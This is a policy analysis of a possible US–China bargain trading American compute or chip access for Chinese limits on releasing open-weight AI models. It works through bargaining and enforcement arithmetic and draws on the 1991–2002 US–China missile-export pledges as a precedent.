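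In July, Transpacifica suggested watching for two signs: closed-only releases from companies that used to publish their best model, and open models with government-required limits. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 later that month counts against the first. Alibaba and Tencent have weakened the hacking abilities of some open models, which could be an example of the second, but it isn't clear that anyone in government told them to.

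The chance that China would hold a model back without a deal probably also depends on the type of danger. China has strong reasons of its own not to release a model that helps people make biological weapons. If it would withhold such a model 80% of the time without a deal, the range would be 0.13 to 0.22 with the other numbers unchanged, so Washington should offer very little for that promise. An ordinary coding model is at the other extreme, because Beijing has no safety reason to hold it back.

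### Why substitutes do more damage

Open models from other countries, or from Chinese companies that escape the rule, could replace those that China withholds. There is little evidence on how easily this would happen, but suppose it erases half of the American gain. There is also a 30% chance that China would withhold its models without a deal. Together these reduce the American gain to 4.2, and the most the United States would offer falls to 4.2/11, or 0.38. China still wants at least 0.47, so no offer would satisfy both countries.

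| Complication | China's minimum | American maximum | Possible deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.67 | 1.09 | 0.67 to 1 |
| 30% chance of free restraint | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Substitutes erase half the gain | 0.67 | 0.55 | None |
| Both of these | 0.47 | 0.38 | None |
| 30% chance that China gets the compute anyway | 0.95 | 1.56 | 0.95 to 1 |

The third row shows that substitution alone can prevent a deal. Free restraint lowers both limits by the same proportion when the two governments are equally unsure, whereas substitution lowers only the American one. China loses at least as much by withholding a model when somebody in France publishes an equally good one, and it may lose more because users who would have waited for the Chinese model will have switched to the French one. On these numbers, a deal is possible only if substitutes erase less than 39% of the American gain.

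Washington can also get part of its gain without a deal. According to The Decoder, the White House was reported in August to favour bans on specific Chinese models over a blanket ban. Such bans might protect American companies from competition at home, but they wouldn't stop criminals abroad from downloading the models. If commercial relief made up 4 of the 12 points and bans achieved all of it, the remaining 8 would put the American maximum at 0.73, which is barely enough for a deal.

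China also has an alternative, since it may be able to buy the compute. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned export controls into something like a bargaining chip, and quoted Treasury Secretary Bessent on extending the idea to other industries: "why not expand it?" If Beijing expects Washington to sell it the compute for money, it has less reason to offer restraint in exchange. The last row of the table shows the case of a 30% chance of such a sale. China's extra benefit from the deal then falls to 10.5, so it would demand almost the full concession. If the chance were above a third, even the full concession would not be enough.

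### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats L as fixed, but L grows if the compute goes into better closed models, which China's military and intelligence services could use without anyone releasing the weights. At an L of 16, the American maximum would be 0.75. Above 18, there would be no deal, even without substitutes. FDD adds that selling the H200 is both an immediate and a long-term concession because it sets a precedent for later negotiations. If each exchange makes the next Chinese demand harder to refuse, the true L is higher than the loss from these chips alone.

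Officials within one government can also disagree about L. Bessent spent months pushing for the November rule on remote access while other advisers, who doubted the value of a trade fight with Beijing, slowed it down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). He is therefore less likely to trade the rule away than his role in the AI talks might suggest. An adviser who thinks China will soon have good chips anyway would put L far lower than Bessent does.

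Groups within China also have different interests. Suppose Washington provides a share of 0.8, and China gains 12 and loses 10. If the developers of open models bear 7 of the loss but get only 5 of the gain, because much of the compute goes to ByteDance and others, they end up with a net loss of 2 while the rest of the country has a net gain of 4. The deal would benefit China overall but hurt the companies that have to carry it out, giving them reason to lobby against it, interpret it narrowly or move staff abroad. Beijing could fix this by giving them more of the compute, but a company that had just lost its best route to foreign users might not trust the state to do so.

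### Paying for restraint could produce more threats

If Washington offers computing power in exchange for a rule, Beijing has a reason not to adopt the rule yet. For example, the ministry might keep automatic licences for the most dangerous models in the final catalogue, when it would otherwise have ended them, so that it can trade their removal later. The offer would then reduce the 30% chance of restraint without a deal. Nothing public suggests that Beijing is doing this, but it would be difficult to detect, since a ministry can always say that it is still studying the comments.

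Trading computing power for restraint could also encourage threats. If withholding one model with strong hacking skills earns a developer a data centre, its competitors have a reason to build such a model and threaten to publish it, and other countries might do the same. The threat is believable if China would profit from publishing the model, but much less so if the model could help start an epidemic in China.

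Washington could reduce the danger by offering a fixed amount of compute, renewed as long as China applies an agreed rule, instead of negotiating an amount for each model. The amount then wouldn't rise when a company trains a more frightening model. Both governments could also adopt the rule as their own safety policy before discussing compute, which would make a later threat to drop the rule look worse.

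A less obvious problem is that Beijing may want to withhold models for reasons unrelated to safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) argues that regulators are looking for new sources of leverage as other countries try to escape their dependence on Chinese rare earths. It recounts how China slowed customs clearance for tunnel boring machines bound for India that Beijing suspected would be used near the disputed border. Models could also provide leverage. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3.

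If the deal barred open releases but allowed private deliveries, Beijing could decide which foreign companies got the newest weights. Washington would then have traded computing power for a deal that gave China a way to pressure Japan. The agreement could limit this by covering only dangerous models, which Japanese companies don't need as a base for their own, and leaving the rest freely available.

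### Who should go first?

Even if both sides liked the terms, either might take what it was promised and stop delivering, and no court could make it continue. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September has no enforcement or verification mechanisms (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026), so a deal would last only if each side preferred to keep it.

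The order of steps matters because neither side can take back published weights or delivered chips. If Washington shipped three years' worth of chips at the start, China could publish its withheld models in the second year and still keep all the chips.

China can stop withholding a model on any day by uploading the file, so it could go first without giving up much security. If Washington then failed to provide remote access to computing power, China would have lost some months of adoption and the model would be older, but China could still publish it. Washington can end remote access just as easily. This suggests that China should first hold back a model for a short period. Washington would then grant access for a similar period and renew it if the restraint continued.

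Washington has already restricted access to a digital product and then restored it. In June 2026 it put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls, which it later lifted, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). A Chinese developer might find this example less reassuring than an American negotiator would, because Washington could quickly cut off access again.

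### When instalments deter a breach

Suppose the deal runs year by year and China's net gain is n each year. At a share of 0.8, n is 12 − 10 = 2. Governments and companies usually care less about next year than about this one, so multiply next year's gain by a weight d between 0 and 1, the year after by d², and so on. After receiving this year's compute, China expects future gains worth

dn + d²n + d³n + … = d·n/(1 − d).

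A breach would end the deal and forfeit all of this, so China will keep the deal as long as the one-off gain from breaking it is no more than d·n/(1 − d). With n = 2, that limit is 18 if d is 0.9 and 2 if d is 0.5.

The weight d includes doubt about whether the deal will last. If China would otherwise weight next year's gain at 0.95 but sees only an 80% chance that Washington will still be honouring the deal, d falls to 0.76. Such doubt is reasonable. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicted in November that Congress would add export controls to the annual defence bill, and that the argument over chips would continue into the 2028 presidential election.

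| Share paid | China's net gain per year | Largest gain from breach it deters, d = 0.9 | d = 0.76 | d = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 18 | 6.3 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 15.8 | 5 |

If China gains 10 by breaking the deal, because it keeps a year's compute and avoids that year's loss from restraint, then a share of 0.7 is too low to deter it, even at d = 0.9. That share is only slightly above China's minimum of 0.67, so China has little to lose if the deal ends. To deter the breach, the share has to be at least V/(dB), which is 0.74 at d = 0.9.

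Washington could also cheat, by accepting a year of restraint and then refusing the access it owed, and the temptation would grow with the amount owed. By the same reasoning, the share can be at most dG/L, which is 0.98 at d = 0.9. As d falls, the minimum share that deters China rises and the maximum share that deters Washington falls, until the two meet at a d of about 0.78. Below that, no share deters both governments. Political uncertainty could therefore make a deal impossible even if both governments would benefit from it in every year it lasted.

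These limits assume that China loses the compute when the deal ends, but it would keep any chips it had already received. Suppose that chips last four years and that each year's licences supply a quarter of the compute that China gets under the deal. After a breach, China would have three-quarters of that compute in the first year, half in the second and a quarter in the third, and would no longer have to exercise restraint. At d = 0.9 and a share of 0.8, the largest gain from a breach that the deal could deter falls from 18 to just under 3. Chip licences would therefore not deter the breach worth 10, though remote access of the same value would.

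A fixed final date also weakens deterrence. In the last year, China has no future licences to lose, so it has a reason to publish model weights. Washington, expecting this, has a reason to stop granting licences earlier. Licences can still run for one year at a time, as long as neither side knows in advance which renewal will be the last.

### Responding to a breach

The calculation assumes that Washington notices every breach and then ends the deal permanently. If it detects only half of all secret transfers, the expected penalty at d = 0.9 falls from 18 to 9, which is too low to deter a transfer worth 10. Most secret transfers would probably earn China less than a public release, though.

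Ending the deal after every leak could give China less reason to keep its promise. A thief might have posted the file, so China would expect to lose the compute eventually even if it complied. If there is a 10% chance each year that a theft ends the deal while China is complying, d drops from 0.9 to 0.81 and the deterrence limit drops from 18 to 8.5.

Suspending access is an alternative. With the same numbers, losing access for one year deters a breach worth up to 1.8, which may be enough to stop a company from uploading a weight file a few weeks early. Deterring a gain of 10 would take an eight-year suspension, and by then the two governments would be negotiating about different technology. A brief suspension would make sense after an early upload or an unexplained leak, and ending the deal would make sense if a company openly published a forbidden model with the Chinese government's approval.

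Washington would also need to act quickly. If the rules gave China six months to explain a forbidden release, a developer could finish a large training run on the rented chips in the meantime. Under a better rule, Washington would pause access within days and restore the lost computing time if the explanation held up.

### Three possible deals

| China gives | Washington gives | What each side can stop |
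| --- | --- | --- |
| A delay of a few months | Renewable remote access | China can publish early; Washington can end access within days |
| A capability threshold | Chip licences | China can publish withheld models; Washington can stop only future deliveries |
| A ban on new open weights | Broad relief, including memory and chipmaking machines | China can publish withheld models; Washington can stop only future supplies and servicing |

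The short delay is the easiest deal to sustain. Suppose China loses 2 points from it and the United States gains 3, with B and L as before. A fair price would be between 13% and 27% of the full concession. At 20%, China would gain a net 1 point a year, enough to deter it from publishing early to avoid the 2-point loss if d is at least 0.67. Washington would keep its side if d were at least 0.73. Both conditions hold when d is 0.76, the value at which the larger deal failed.

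This assumes that the United States gains one and a half times what China loses. If substitutes halved the American gain, the American maximum would fall to 0.14, barely above China's minimum. Washington would also have to limit how much computing power it offered. A cluster big enough to train the next flagship model would be far too much in exchange for a few months' delay, but extra capacity for serving customers might be about right.

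A threshold would give the United States more security, but chip licences would be a poor offer in exchange because China would keep the delivered chips after a breach. Remote access would be a better offer, perhaps with a small number of chips added after some years of compliance. China would also give up more each year, as more models reached the fixed level of danger. If V began at 10 and grew by 10% a year while the compute stayed worth 12, China's net gain would be 2 in the first year, 1 in the second and slightly below zero in the third. The two sides would have to plan for the United States to provide more compute over time, or agree on when a danger had become so common that withholding models no longer helped.

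Negotiators would do better to start from the Chinese draft's entries on malicious code and finding vulnerabilities than from its threshold of 2 trillion weights, because a model's size is a poor measure of its hacking skill. Akin warns, though, that the scope of the controls is still unsettled.

A full ban in exchange for broad relief has the most obvious problems. If China loses more than 15 from the ban, no share of the concession is enough, and giving up every small model could easily mean a loss that large. Adding chipmaking machines would raise B but also L, probably by a lot, because the machines would keep producing chips long after a breach. The gain from a breach would also be greater because China could publish several years' worth of withheld models at once, although the older ones would have lost much of their value.

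### A simulated negotiation

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) had language models play 13 parties affected by the American chip controls of October 2022, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese AI developers and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, played all the parties, with instructions based on each party's public record. Each party first chose actions to take on its own, then proposed joint actions that the others could accept, change or reject.

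Over six rounds the parties formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese party. When the researchers required every party to approach a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The resulting deals included an exchange of compute for safety and a category of weaker chips that both sides could verify. The parties did not trade the most advanced chips.

Le and colleagues conclude that the parties can bargain with their rivals but prefer not to. This is weak evidence about real governments. The researchers note that the difference between the two runs comes from the instruction. A language model told to include a rival will write a plausible deal with one, but it doesn't have to get that deal through Congress. The compute-for-safety exchange also wasn't a promise to withhold weights, and the scenario predates the dispute about Chinese open models. In the study's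 own tests, models that each played a single party were worse at predicting whom a policy would help or harm than one model that considered all the parties at once.

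## An earlier exchange of Chinese restraint for American technology

From 1991 to the early 2000s, the United States repeatedly cut China off from American satellites and other technology because Chinese companies were selling missile technology abroad. It eased the limits in 1992, 1994 and 2000, each time in exchange for a Chinese promise of restraint. These exchanges are a closer precedent for a deal on open-weight models than the H20 exchange of 2025, in which China offered rare earths rather than restraint.

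The promises were based on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group of states that limit their missile exports. The United States and six allies founded it in April 1987, according to *Missile Technology*, a chapter on American export controls. Its voluntary rules are strictest for Category I, which includes complete missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Category II includes components and materials. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, explains that 500 kg was the estimated minimum weight of a country's first nuclear weapon, and that 300 km was the range of the Soviet Scud-B missile. China did not help write these rules and was not a member.

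### The promise of 1992 and the M-11

In mid-1991 the Bush administration found that Chinese companies had transferred technology for the M-11, a short-range missile, to Pakistan. Kan (2003) records in *China*, a report for the US Congress, that the resulting sanctions stopped exports of missile technology, of fast computers that can help with flight tests, and of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. The satellites probably mattered most. China Great Wall, a state company and one of the two companies named in the sanctions, had begun launching satellites for foreign customers in 1990. A satellite built by an American company needed an American licence to travel to the launch site, even when the customer was Australian.

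Secretary of State James Baker obtained a verbal promise in Beijing in November 1991 that China would follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and China's foreign minister confirmed it in a secret letter the following February. The Foreign Ministry then said publicly that China would follow the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters" once Washington lifted the sanctions. President Bush waived them on 23 March 1992, so the United States acted first and then had to rely on its own intelligence agencies to judge whether China was complying.

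The two governments still disagreed about whether the promise covered the M-11. The missile reportedly had a range of 280 km with an 800 kg payload, which China said put it below the 300 km limit. The Americans replied that it would fly farther than 300 km with a payload of only 500 kg. Baker told reporters that Chinese officials had accepted that the promise covered the M-11, and Wolfsthal argues that they at least knew how Washington interpreted it. The same argument could arise over an AI model that stayed below a capability threshold with one set of tools but crossed it with another.

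### Sanctions again, and the statement of 1994

In September 1992 Bush decided to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan. About two months later, China may have sent M-11 missiles or parts to Pakistan. Kan and Wolfsthal think this may have been retaliation. Chinese officials denied breaking their promise and refused to discuss their dealings with Pakistan unless Washington reversed the sale to Taiwan. If it was retaliation, a dispute over Taiwan had undone an agreement about missiles within months. An agreement about open weights could fail in the same way, however well it defined the models it covered.

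The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on 11 Chinese companies in August 1993 for sending M-11 equipment to Pakistan. It had not yet concluded that Pakistan had received complete missiles. Officials immediately disagreed about whether the sanctions covered satellite exports. The State Department thought they banned all such exports, while the Commerce Department thought they banned none. Manufacturers lobbied hard for the Commerce Department's view. The chairman of Martin Marietta wrote to Vice President Al Gore that the sanctions made American companies look like unreliable suppliers.

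In January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites, which made it easier to license three of them. China had not yet promised anything new, and Wolfsthal saw no noticeable change in its behaviour. The American manufacturers wanted the sales whether or not China restrained its missile exporters. Nvidia would have a similar interest in a chip deal, and would probably argue against suspending licences after a breach.

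The two governments reached a second agreement on 4 October 1994. Once Washington lifted the 1993 sanctions, China would not export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. According to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), a missile counted if it could generate enough energy to do this, whatever range and payload its maker advertised. MTCR members had committed only to a strong presumption against such exports, so on this point China promised more than they had. The logic of inherent capability also applies to testing which skills an AI model regains after some further training.

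The agreement was less clear about components. *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994) reports that Secretary of State Warren Christopher called it a "global and verifiable" ban on missiles and their components. But the State Department's fact sheet of the same day described a ban on missiles only, left missile-related exports to later talks, and described no means of verification. China's foreign minister never mentioned the M-11 in public, and American officials worried privately that his silence would cause trouble.

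The waiver took effect on 1 November and allowed China to buy American satellites worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *China and Arms* in the Los Angeles Times. Wolfsthal points out that the agreement was identical to the previous one except for its provision on inherent capability. Washington had therefore lifted two sets of sanctions in exchange for nearly the same promise.

### Satellites that helped Chinese rockets

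The satellite trade also created a security problem. The Long March rockets that launched American satellites had much in common with China's intercontinental missiles, and some used the same boosters. In February 1996, a Long March rocket exploded after liftoff, destroying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause, so Loral led a review with other satellite companies, and the Chinese received a draft of the report.

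A Pentagon agency concluded in 1997 that Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, had made China's nuclear missiles significantly more reliable. Loral denied giving China missile guidance technology, but an American admiral said in 1998 that any such transfers had improved the missiles "only incrementally". Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002. In 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million.

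A compute concession would carry a more direct risk of this kind, because Chinese developers would rent or buy chips to build better models, whereas China's engineers learned from American satellite companies by accident. The affair also made Congress warier of satellite exports. In 1998 it passed a law that returned satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department, which made it harder for the United States to deliver its side of any later bargain.

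### The pledge of November 2000

Chinese companies continued to sell missile parts. Scoblic (2000), in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, cites a CIA report that they increased their help to Pakistan in early 1999 and also supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. In February 2000 Washington stopped processing applications to launch American satellites in China.

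On 21 November 2000 China's Foreign Ministry said it had no intention of helping any country "in any way" to develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It promised to publish a list of missile-related goods, including those with civilian uses, and to require a licence to export them. Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000) reprints the statement. The promise was a real change, because China had insisted for years that it had the right to sell missile parts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*.

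Less than an hour later, the State Department announced that in return it was waiving the sanctions that American law required for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, resuming the processing of satellite licences, and reopening talks on extending an agreement about commercial launches. China may have had reasons besides satellites. One American official suggested to Scoblic that Beijing was also acknowledging the administration's work on a law giving China permanent normal trade relations. Some senators were pushing for another law that would have made sanctions compulsory.

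At the same time, Washington announced that complete missiles had gone to Pakistan. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, notes that the Clinton administration took eight years to reach this conclusion. Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, said officials had insisted on a high standard of evidence because sanctions had serious consequences. This is a good argument for a mild first penalty in an AI deal, such as a short suspension of access, which officials could impose before they were certain of a violation.

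When a reporter asked whether China's government had known about the sales, Boucher called it "a hard question to answer" because some of the exporters belonged to ministries, and the waiver allowed both governments to avoid answering it.

In early 2001, within months of the new pledge, a Chinese company delivered 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan, according to a newspaper report that Kan cites. That September, the United States imposed two-year sanctions on China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation. American law extended such sanctions to all Chinese government activity in missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft, so sanctions over one company's exports ended satellite licences for the whole Chinese space industry.

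A rule like this gives a government a strong reason to control every exporter, but it also punishes companies that did nothing wrong. In an AI deal with such a rule, Moonshot could lose its rented chips because an unrelated start-up published a forbidden model.

The two sides also argued about contracts that Chinese companies had signed before the pledge. China wanted to exclude at least one of them, according to a journalist's question at a Chinese briefing in 2002. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Continue Missile Proliferation Talks* reports that Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted China to address American concerns about such contracts before satellite licensing could resume. Negotiators on AI would likewise have to decide whether an agreement covered models that companies had already trained or promised to customers when it began.

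### China's control list

China signed its missile export rules into effect on 22 August 2002 and published them three days later, as the American deputy secretary of state arrived in Beijing. China had promised 21 months earlier to publish the rules "at an early date". The State Council's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (2002) require a licence even for gifts, technical assistance and scientific cooperation. A foreign buyer must state how it will use the goods and promise not to pass them on without the Chinese government's consent. Exporters also need a licence for items that aren't on the control list if they know, or should know, that the buyer will use them directly in a programme to develop missiles for weapons of mass destruction.

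In *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles*, Liu (2002) said that China's list included some items missing from the MTCR's and left out a few that Chinese experts considered irrelevant. He dismissed the argument about old contracts because every relevant export now needed a licence, regardless of when the parties had agreed to it. Liu also said that the United States had made a commitment on satellite launches in November 2000 and should honour it.

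He had a point, though Washington had promised very little. It had agreed only to process licence applications, not to approve them, and the new sanctions ended even that less than a year later. By October 2003 China had not launched a commercial satellite since 2000, according to Kan, and sanctions on another Chinese company had just extended the ban for two more years. If the United States offered compute in exchange for restraint, Beijing would be wise to ask for a specific amount rather than a promise to consider applications.

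The United States complained that China had introduced a law but had not stopped the exports. *China Issues Missile Export Controls* (Gordon 2002) quotes Boucher as saying that the test would be enforcement and "a real reduction in problematic exports". China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members had not admitted China as of early 2015.

### Fewer missiles, more parts

In the late 1980s China sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,500 km, and it later supplied M-11s to Pakistan. The best evidence that the bargains worked is that Kan's account of Pakistan after the pledge of 2000 describes transfers of components and technical help, but not of complete missiles. American intelligence reported that in late 2003 Chinese companies were helping Pakistan towards serial production of its own short-range missiles, and that they were still supplying missile-related items in 2011.

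It is hard to say how much the satellites contributed to this change. Pakistan needed fewer Chinese missiles once it could build its own, and Beijing had other reasons to want better relations with Washington. American officials might also have missed some sales, given that they were uncertain about the M-11 for eight years. China's restraint on complete missiles was still useful, because a buyer needs time and engineers to turn parts into a working weapon, but it could no longer keep missiles from a country that had learned to make them.

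The American evidence doesn't settle how much Beijing knew about the continued transfers. A Senate aide told the Arms Control Association that the transfers were so blatant they were "surely deliberate". Liu blamed a very few individuals and said Washington hadn't given Beijing details of what the sanctioned companies had allegedly done. The head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency testified in 2004 that Chinese companies had acted without the government's knowledge "in some cases", which implies that the government knew in others.

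### How a missile differs from a weight file

In both cases, Beijing would restrain companies that profit from spreading a technology, and Washington would give Chinese industry access to something it needs. But a company has to build each missile and ship it to a government that wants it, so after a first illegal sale Washington still has good reason to prevent a second. Uploading a model's weights once makes them available to everyone, so a new promise after a breach could cover only later models.

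China's missile rules also depend on knowing who the buyer is. An official can reject a suspicious customer or revoke a licence if the customer breaks its commitments. Washington can sanction the buyer too, as it did with Pakistan's Ministry of Defence in 2000. Neither approach works for a model that anyone can download anonymously, so an AI rule would have to require an assessment of the model itself before release.

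Restraint on AI is easier in some ways. An open release by a known company is public at once, so Washington wouldn't need eight years to establish that it had happened. A missile maker that gives up a sale loses all the revenue from it, whereas Moonshot could keep a model's weights private and still sell access.

The trade in parts and know-how is the most worrying part of the precedent for an AI deal. If China agreed to withhold the weights of models with dangerous hacking skills, a Chinese developer could comply and still send engineers, training code and data to a partner in the Gulf, which would then train and publish a similar model. China's draft export catalogue covers source code and training methods as well as weights, but the ministry has promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology. If an agreement ended automatic licensing only for weights, a developer could still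 publish most of what a well-equipped partner would need to train the model again.

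## Whether release restraint belongs in US–China talks

In the missile bargains, American diplomats negotiated over satellites and missile exports together. Most American specialists who wrote about the 2026 AI talks advise against linking chips and AI models in this way, and some would also leave limits on open weights out of the talks. The few who favour a trade think Washington has little else that Beijing wants as much as chips.

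### Reasons for keeping chips out

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own models safer because it believes this protects its own country, whatever the other does. Officials would share what they had learned about new threats and how to test for them, but neither side would have any obligation to the other. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, would share some techniques even with an adversary, such as one that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He would not go ahead if Chinese officials wanted only looser chip controls, because he thinks safety work done as a half-hearted concession won't succeed.

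This objection is stronger against a promise to observe a capability threshold than against a promise to delay release. A threshold depends on careful testing, which a developer could do badly while appearing to comply. A delay requires much less commitment, since a company can withhold a model's weights for six months without caring about AI safety.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), another Carnegie researcher, rejects "chips for safety" with little argument, but he explains why China may need less persuading than it did in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory now has its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has said their results were similar to his company's. If Chinese experts already worry about the same abilities, Washington can discuss tests with them without offering chips in return. The two sides could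 still agree that an ability is dangerous and be far from a deal to withhold models that have it.

MacCarthy and Schonander would let officials discuss how to make open models more secure, which they call an unsolved technical problem, but not whether China should publish fewer of them. They expect Beijing to see pressure to publish less as an attempt to use safety talks to hold back its industry. They say release restrictions might enter the dialogue eventually, once the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Their concern about pressure would be weaker if Washington offered something valuable in return.

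Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also raises the effect on allies. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan plan their industries around American chip policy, which has changed repeatedly since 2025. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, points out that Washington pressed these governments to accept economic losses for shared security. If Washington traded the controls away, they could ask why their companies should keep losing sales. The problem would be worst for chipmaking machines, because the Dutch company ASML makes some of the most important ones. Licences for a few rented data centres would probably cause less resentment.

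### McGuire's plan to tighten the controls first

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire says an effective agreement is unattainable as long as China thinks it can catch up. This is more pessimistic than MacCarthy and Schonander's description of him as wanting the dialogue to negotiate limits on both countries' AI. He estimates that China is about eight months behind and would tighten the chip controls until the gap reached 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then have reason to fear American AI and might accept limits on its own models in return for modest limits on American ones. Until then, officials could hold talks on safety alone.

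McGuire would therefore keep chips off the agenda but still use them as leverage. He would offer China American restraint in return, but it's not clear that a president would deliver it with the United States so far ahead. In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and gave the American lead as the reason, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A two-year lead would be unlikely to make him more willing to slow down.

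Even without a negotiated promise from Beijing, tighter controls would help by slowing the training of new Chinese models, which would delay the release of their weights. But the delay would apply to harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and developers would still be free to publish a dangerous model once it was finished.

### The case for using chips as payment

Mallaby made his fullest case for trading looser chip controls for a safety pact in an April 2026 essay for the New York Times. As Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026) summarises it, he thinks the two countries are nearly level in AI and that Chinese companies have got round the chip controls by renting computing capacity abroad. His model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains a similar trade, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons gained a claim to help with civilian nuclear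 energy.

The strongest version of this argument is about timing. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that the controls have slowed China but says they only postpone its catching up. If so, Washington's leverage shrinks every year. It could trade access to computing power now for a release rule, which would still be useful after China had enough chips of its own. If it waits, China will eventually publish models as dangerous as Mythos, and Washington will have nothing left to offer in exchange for restraint. McGuire expects American leverage to grow, in which case Washington should wait for better terms. Much of the disagreement over linkage is about which forecast is right.

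The Institute for Law & AI has published a more general plan called "Chips for Peace". Participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and use tools such as export controls on hardware and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The plan starts with the United States and its allies, so an exchange with China would mean extending it to a rival.

Phillips-Robins shows how Washington could release chips in stages, though he was writing about trade and rare earths, not AI safety. The Commerce Department could approve each batch only after Beijing had made progress on a given issue. The department used this tactic in the Middle East in 2025. Six months after Trump announced sales of millions of chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, it had approved 35,000, reportedly in part because Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments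 first.

Washington has not been so careful with China. Phillips-Robins notes that Trump seems to have got nothing in return for allowing H200 sales in December 2025. Beijing has another reason to wait because, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November 2026 that China could have Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

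The November rule on remote access weakens Mallaby's claim that the controls don't work, since it restricts the rentals he had in mind, but it also gives Washington more to trade. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

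### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Chinese officials have not publicly offered to limit open weights in return for chips. Before the May summit, Ambassador Xie Feng called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". He sounded open to some restraint but didn't say on what. The Los Angeles Times describes a less accommodating official view, in which the danger comes from American companies pursuing ever more general AI with little government control. A negotiator who believed this could reasonably ask why limits should start with Chinese open models.

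AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes the views of scholars who influence the debate in Beijing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing and incidents, but says China would not accept a passive role in rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat open-source models and cloud services as security threats. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises for AI emergencies. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the 2024 understanding that humans, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. None of the three asks for chips in these summaries.

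Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants at Cai's centre, does connect chips with the talks. It calls the chip issue the most consequential and easily checked test of both sides' sincerity, but says China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. American licences for the H200 require testing, which already raises Chinese fears of tampering. Trading chips for release restraint would add a condition on how Chinese companies publish their models.

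If this is how Beijing thinks, it would object to the form of a deal as much as to what it had to give up. A release condition in an Nvidia licence would look like American regulation of Chinese companies. Beijing could more easily accept two separate announcements, in which China adopted its own safety rule and the United States changed its licensing policy soon afterwards. The two governments handled the missile pledge of November 2000 this way.

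### What the governments discussed in 2026

At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Anyone can get hold of an open-weight model, so this aim, taken literally, requires limits on open release, though he did not say so. American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools was one of three AI topics planned for the summit, but Loke and Casper note in The Wire China that nobody had officially confirmed this.

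It is also unclear whether the presidents discussed chips. MLex reported that they avoided the subject, and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said it was not a major topic. Trump told reporters that it "didn't come up" and then, according to Fudan University, that it "did come up" and "something could happen on that". During the visit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. Four months later, those chips were still not shipping, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

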